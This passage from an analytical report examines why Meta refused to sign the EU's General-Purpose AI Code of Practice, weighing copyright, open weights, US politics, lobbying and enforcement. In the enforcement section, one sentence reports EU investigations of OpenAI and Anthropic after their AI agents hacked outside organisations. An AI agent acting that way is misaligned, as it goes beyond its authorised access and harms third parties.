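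Kaplan could have made a better version of this argument. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, because the Act reserves that for formal European standards. The Commission also checks signatories against the Code, so any measure stricter than the Act becomes binding on them in practice. A company that disliked the rule on outside evaluators would have had a sensible reason to stay out of the safety chapter, but much less reason to refuse the transparency chapter, which is largely a documentation form.

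The final Code also weakened Kaplan's February complaint about open-source models. It ends a developer's duty to protect a model's weights from theft once the developer publishes them. However, the safety chapter still requires developers to monitor risks after release, which is harder when anyone can run the model privately.

The Commission replied that companies were free not to sign, and restated the consequences it had already published.

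### The "Stop the Clock" letter

In the same post, Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European companies, including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", according to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. He said Meta shared their concern that "this over-reach" would hold back AI models in Europe.

The companies sent the letter on 3 July, a week before the Commission published the final Code, and asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act's main obligations. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint about "overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". The pause would have covered the duties for general-purpose models, so the letter was relevant to Meta's situation, but it was not about the Code and did not endorse Meta's refusal.

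The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral was among the companies asking for a delay, which the Commission declined. Unlike Meta, Mistral still signed the Code.

The letter fits better with Meta's separate campaign to delay the AI Act, a demand the company shared with the 44 companies. Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), the German register's entry for Meta's subsidiary, describes a campaign for a pause in implementing the Act and lists papers that the company sent to ministries and members of parliament from 19 May 2025.

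### Who signed

About a week before Kaplan's post, OpenAI said it would sign the Code. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign too, and praised the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* reproduces his remarks. Anthropic supported the Code as a step towards transparency and safety.

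Google is the most useful comparison because it shared many of Meta's complaints. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* notes that Google criticised the Code publicly in February, in the same weeks as Meta. When Google agreed to sign at the end of July, it still warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, singling out copyright and trade secrets. It evidently decided that it could sign and keep arguing. Meta's stated objections therefore can't fully explain its refusal.

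xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta could have made a similar choice and signed only the chapters it found acceptable.

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, with xAI recorded separately. The Commission gives no reason for the lower number. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were still listed, and Meta was still absent. Apple and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were also absent, but Meta was the only leading American developer of frontier models to have publicly rejected the whole Code.

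### Meta's lobbying after the refusal

Meta kept trying to change the Code after refusing to sign it. On 5 September 2025, its German subsidiary sent the economy ministry a three-page paper. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025) summarises the subsidiary's request to revise and harmonise the Code, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models and the transparency templates.

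Meta sent the digital ministry further papers on the AI Act in February and March 2026. It also lobbied for a lean German law to implement the Act, with the Federal Network Agency as regulator. Meta would have had little reason to care which German agency enforced the Act if it planned to leave the market or ignore the rules. Its lobbyists were still working on the details, much as they had in 2023, while Kaplan publicly attacked the EU's direction.

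### The labelling code

In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a different AI Act code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the labelling code), published on 10 June. It helps companies comply with Article 50, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible disclosure of deepfakes. The Commission's first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

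In Meta's statement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch wrote that the signature reflected work the company had been doing since February 2024, when it announced its approach to labelling AI content on its platforms. But he warned that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people and add regulatory complexity for providers.

Signing the labelling code doesn't reverse Meta's 2025 refusal. The labelling code concerns what AI systems produce. It does not require Meta to respect opt-outs when collecting training data, document its models or let outsiders evaluate them, and signing it has no effect on how Meta proves compliance with Articles 53 and 55. It was also easier for Meta to accept, because Meta already labelled AI content and belonged to an industry coalition developing technical standards for tracing the origin of content. Reinisch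 did not mention the GPAI Code or withdraw any of Kaplan's objections. Still, his statement shows that Meta was willing to sign an AI Act code despite doubts about where the rules were heading.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before that date, including Llama 4 and its predecessors. Newer models such as Muse Glimmer don't get that extra time.

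The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's availability. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Meta's size, the 3% limit is the higher one, and each $100 billion of annual turnover would allow a fine of up to $3 billion.

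The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had questioned some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, and more than 30 companies about copyright, but she did not name them. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral did not immediately reply when asked whether the Commission had contacted them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Meta's silence is therefore not evidence of whether it received a request.

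The requests suggest that staying outside the Code only partly frees a company from it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the AI Office judges non-signatories against the Code too. Meta could still argue that a particular measure exceeds the Act, but it would have to make that argument to the regulator for each measure it disputes.

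Signing the code evidently does not shield a company from investigation, since the first publicly reported investigations involved signatories. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September, a Commission spokesperson had said that the EU could even recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

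By early December 2026 the AI Office had announced no action against Meta's models. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), an October article whose headline names Google and Meta, covers draft procedural rules for all developers rather than any action against the two companies. Under the draft, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, with a maximum of ten years. The Commission said non-signatories might face extra scrutiny. This may be happening in private correspondence, but there is no public sign of it yet in Meta's case.

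## How have observers explained Meta's harder line, and which explanations fit the evidence?

Kaplan briefly explained Meta's refusal to sign the GPAI Code, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Journalists, scholars and campaigners have offered other explanations, some reaching back to 2023. None cites internal Meta documents about the decision, so the best available test of each explanation is to look for other evidence we would expect if it were right.

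### Copyright and the content of the Code

Meta said it objected to what the Code required. Kaplan's post didn't single out copyright, but other observers did. The economic think tank Bruegel argued in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that developers could easily comply with the transparency and safety chapters, but that copyright was harder because copyright duties shrink the supply of training data and licensing raises its price. Will Shanklin of Engadget pointed to the Code's restrictions on pirated material, according to InsideHook's *Meta Pushes Back Against the EU's AI Code of Practice*.

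Meta was facing legal trouble over pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued the company in California over the training of Llama. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than expected. It then torrented them from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer books for free whether or not they are under copyright. Torrenting is a form of file-sharing in which people who download a file usually also upload parts of it to others.

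On 25 June 2025, about three weeks before Kaplan's post, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on the books was fair use, an American exception to copyright. He left open the possibility that other authors could win by showing that AI-generated books dilute the market for theirs. The ruling did not settle whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books while torrenting them. The court will not hear arguments on that claim until 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

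Winning on fair use does not help Meta in Europe. EU law instead has an exception for text and data mining, which applies only if the developer had lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (2025) includes both conditions in what signatories "hereby acknowledge". A company defending its downloads from shadow libraries might well hesitate to sign that, although Meta has not said that it hesitated for this reason.

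The final text was also stricter than earlier drafts in two places. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that, according to lawyers at William Fry, a duty to make reasonable efforts to avoid infringing websites had become a duty to exclude them. The drafters had also long insisted on a firm commitment only for robots.txt, the file that sets out what web crawlers may visit, and had proposed "best efforts" for other opt-out signals, according to *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) by COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain. The final Code requires signatories to comply with other widely adopted signals too.

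Copyright is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic backed the Code three days after Kaplan's post, even though its position on pirated books was arguably worse than Meta's. A federal court had recently ordered Anthropic to stand trial for downloading books from pirate libraries, Music Business Worldwide reported.

Refusing to sign also would not have protected Meta from copyright claims. The chapter states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, and that signatories remain liable under national rules. Its list of websites to exclude covers only those recognised by European courts or authorities as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

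Meta may since have changed how it gets books. Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026) reports that court filings by writers suing Meta describe an internal slide deck that called pirated book datasets "Unsafe" and proposed buying and scanning printed books. These are the plaintiffs' claims, and Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed. If the claims are accurate, Meta has reduced one possible conflict with the Code but still has not signed it.

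Copyright is therefore a plausible reason for refusing the copyright chapter. It is a poor reason for refusing all three.

### Open weights

Kaplan gave a different reason in February 2025, saying the draft created hurdles for Western open-source models. City AM ran a headline on the same theme in July, about Zuckerberg's "open source gamble" colliding with EU regulation.

The complaint has some basis in the text. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories of the safety chapter recognise the importance of cooperating with "licensees, downstream modifiers, and downstream providers" when they assess risks. The chapter says this may involve agreements to share information. Such cooperation is difficult for a company that publishes its weights and may never learn who has modified them.

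Publishing weights also correlates roughly with not signing the Code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Models from non-signatories scored higher on documenting training data (51.2% against 45.1%), and *MÖVE* suggests this is plausibly because more of them had open weights. But geography may explain the correlation. None of the companies from outside Europe and the United States in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) had signed any part of the Code, and several of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

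Mistral is a better comparison, because it publishes open-weight models and still signed the code. The code also eases some requirements for open models. Its transparency chapter repeats the Act's exemption for open-source models. Its copyright chapter normally requires signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, but a developer using an open-source licence need only warn users in the documentation.

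If openness was the main obstacle, Meta's objection should have weakened as it closed its best models in 2026. The first Muse Spark, released in April, was closed. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish its weights. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, and kept it proprietary. Later that month it released Muse Spark Open with open weights, as it had the smaller Muse Glimmer in August.

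Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggested that releasing some models openly while keeping the most advanced closed suits the AI Act, whose exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. However, Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, and did not cite European law. The exemption also saves a developer only some paperwork, so it is too small to explain much.

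By October 2026, Meta's most capable model no longer had the problem Kaplan had described, yet Meta had not signed the Code. This suggests that open weights don't fully explain Meta's refusal, but it isn't decisive. The Code's copyright policy must cover every general-purpose model that a signatory places on the EU market, so signing would also have affected Muse Spark Open. Meta's reasons for staying out in 2026 may also differ from its reasons for refusing in 2025.

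### American politics

Campaigners link the tech companies' harder line to Donald Trump's return to the White House. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said the companies had "successfully tapped into the Trump administration's hostility towards the EU" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*). SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, argued in *Innovation or irrelevance* that the companies turned to the US government when their usual lobbying did not get them everything they wanted.

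Those claims are about Big Tech in general, but Meta did change visibly in January 2025. Kaplan, a Republican and former deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush, replaced Clegg, a former leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats. In a video on 7 January, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking programme, and said that European laws were institutionalising censorship and making it difficult to build anything innovative in Europe. He also promised to work with Trump against governments that were "going after American companies". A few days later, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that EU fines on American technology firms were almost like a tariff.

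Zuckerberg was talking mainly about content moderation and fines, not the AI Act. But Kaplan attacked the draft Code four weeks later, and the administration soon took a similar position. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance warned an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in late April that the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter objecting to the Code.

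Politics can explain only part of Meta's harder line. Meta withheld its products and stayed out of the AI Pact between June and September 2024, while Clegg still ran global affairs and before Trump won the election. The US Mission's letter became public almost three months after Kaplan had called the Code unworkable, so it can't have prompted his opposition, though it may have reinforced it.

Washington's support may have made refusing look less risky for Meta, but other American companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had the same support, and most of the leading ones signed.

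Meta seems to have sought out political allies more actively than before. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one in the previous term. The increase is hard to interpret, partly because the election returned more far-right members. The earlier figure may be too low, because Parliament did not require all members to publish their meetings until late 2023. Many of the recent meetings also took place after Meta had refused the Code.

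### Refusal as bargaining

Another explanation is that Meta resisted to win softer rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call delay a "tried and tested industry lobbying tactic" that gives companies more time to weaken the AI Act. In its submission to a Commission consultation on simplifying digital law, Meta openly asked the EU to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement to allow time for "meaningful reforms".

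Some of those reforms came in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Its changes to the AI Act postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were postponed by a year, to August 2028.

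The delay did not give Meta the pause it had asked for, because the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. Their enforcement began on schedule in August 2026, as the Commission confirmed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The delay helped companies that deploy or sell high-risk systems more than those affected mainly as model developers.

The proposed changes to the GDPR were closer to Meta's interests. The Commission suggested a new Article 88c stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when developing AI. Meta already relied on that legal basis, and the Cologne court had provisionally accepted it, so the article would mostly have made Meta's existing position more secure.

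Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's wording with the industry's requests, and the two often match closely. For example, the trade association DigitalEurope asked for an end to the mandatory registration of AI systems. The Commission then proposed removing the requirement to register systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

But a match does not prove that lobbying caused the change, let alone that Meta's lobbying did. Most of the requests in the comparison come from trade associations, Google and Microsoft, and Meta is quoted only in the section on delay. Campaigners themselves attribute the GDPR change on automated decisions mainly to insurers.

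The Commission had other reasons to act. The "Stop the Clock" letter from 44 European companies had asked for a delay, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had criticised the AI Act. SOMO points out that Draghi heard from Meta and other technology companies while writing the report, so it was not wholly independent of their influence.

Officials and politicians also disagreed about the package. A spokesperson told The Brussels Times that the Commission "firmly rejects" the campaigners' allegations and that civil society had had an equal opportunity to contribute. Meta did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. In Parliament, the Social Democrats called the proposal unacceptable deregulation, while the right-wing ECR group considered it "good news, but not enough".

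Bargaining explains Kaplan's threat in February better than his refusal in July. In February the drafters could still make concessions, and they did. But Meta was one of many critics, and COMMUNIA reported that the drafters dropped the checks on other parties' datasets after criticism from "all categories of stakeholders". By July the text was final, so the only concession Meta could still win by refusing it was a later revision. Its German subsidiary did request one in September.

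### Continuity since 2023

Meta's position may hardly have changed. SOMO describes Big Tech's lobbying in Europe as one long campaign, in which companies argue that regulation will harm innovation and keep lobbying after the law has passed. SOMO is a campaign group describing an entire industry, but much of Meta's record fits its account.

In its September 2023 paper, Meta already opposed a separate regime for foundation models and sought special treatment for open releases. LeCun's public remarks that year were also blunt.

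Part of the apparent hardening may come from the legislative calendar. In 2023 there was no code to sign, so companies could only try to change the draft law by proposing amendments and talking to governments. The Commission first asked them to sign something in September 2024, when it introduced the AI Pact. The GPAI Code followed, three weeks before the duties it covered began to apply. Meta signed neither. A company whose views stayed the same could have looked cooperative in 2023 and defiant in 2025 only because its options had changed.

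Continuity doesn't explain everything, though. Meta's tone sharpened between the AI Pact and the GPAI Code, and its requests also grew, from redrafting individual articles in 2023 to pausing the whole Act in 2025.

### Timing, Google and the labelling code

The Code's schedule explains why Meta had to decide in July 2025, whatever its reasons. American politics is the best-fitting explanation for Meta's change in tone at the start of that year, because Kaplan's appointment, Zuckerberg's video and the first public attack on the Code all came within about five weeks. The privacy dispute shows that Meta's conflict with European regulators was already well under way by then.

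Google's decision to sign is harder to explain. Google shared many of Meta's complaints, including those about copyright, and had the same support from Washington, so continuity, copyright and politics don't easily explain why the two companies chose differently. Open weights are a better explanation, since Meta's leading models in mid-2025 were open and Google's were closed, but Mistral also released open models and still signed. Google may have valued the legal certainty of signing more than Meta did. No single explanation accounts for Meta being the only leading American developer to reject the entire Code.

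Meta signed the labelling code in July 2026, which counts most clearly against a purely political explanation. Trump was still in office, and a company that opposed EU rules on principle would have had little reason to sign. In *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026), the Italian journalist Luca De Biase wrote that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds but had evidently been won over. He also gave a more practical reason for any company to sign, since doing so makes it easier to defend against accusations about the use of AI in content.

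The practical explanation, that Meta responded to what each code would have required of it, is more convincing. Meta never withdrew its objections to the GPAI Code, and the labelling code consisted mostly of measures Meta had already adopted. However, copyright or open weights alone can't explain why Meta turned down every chapter of the GPAI Code.
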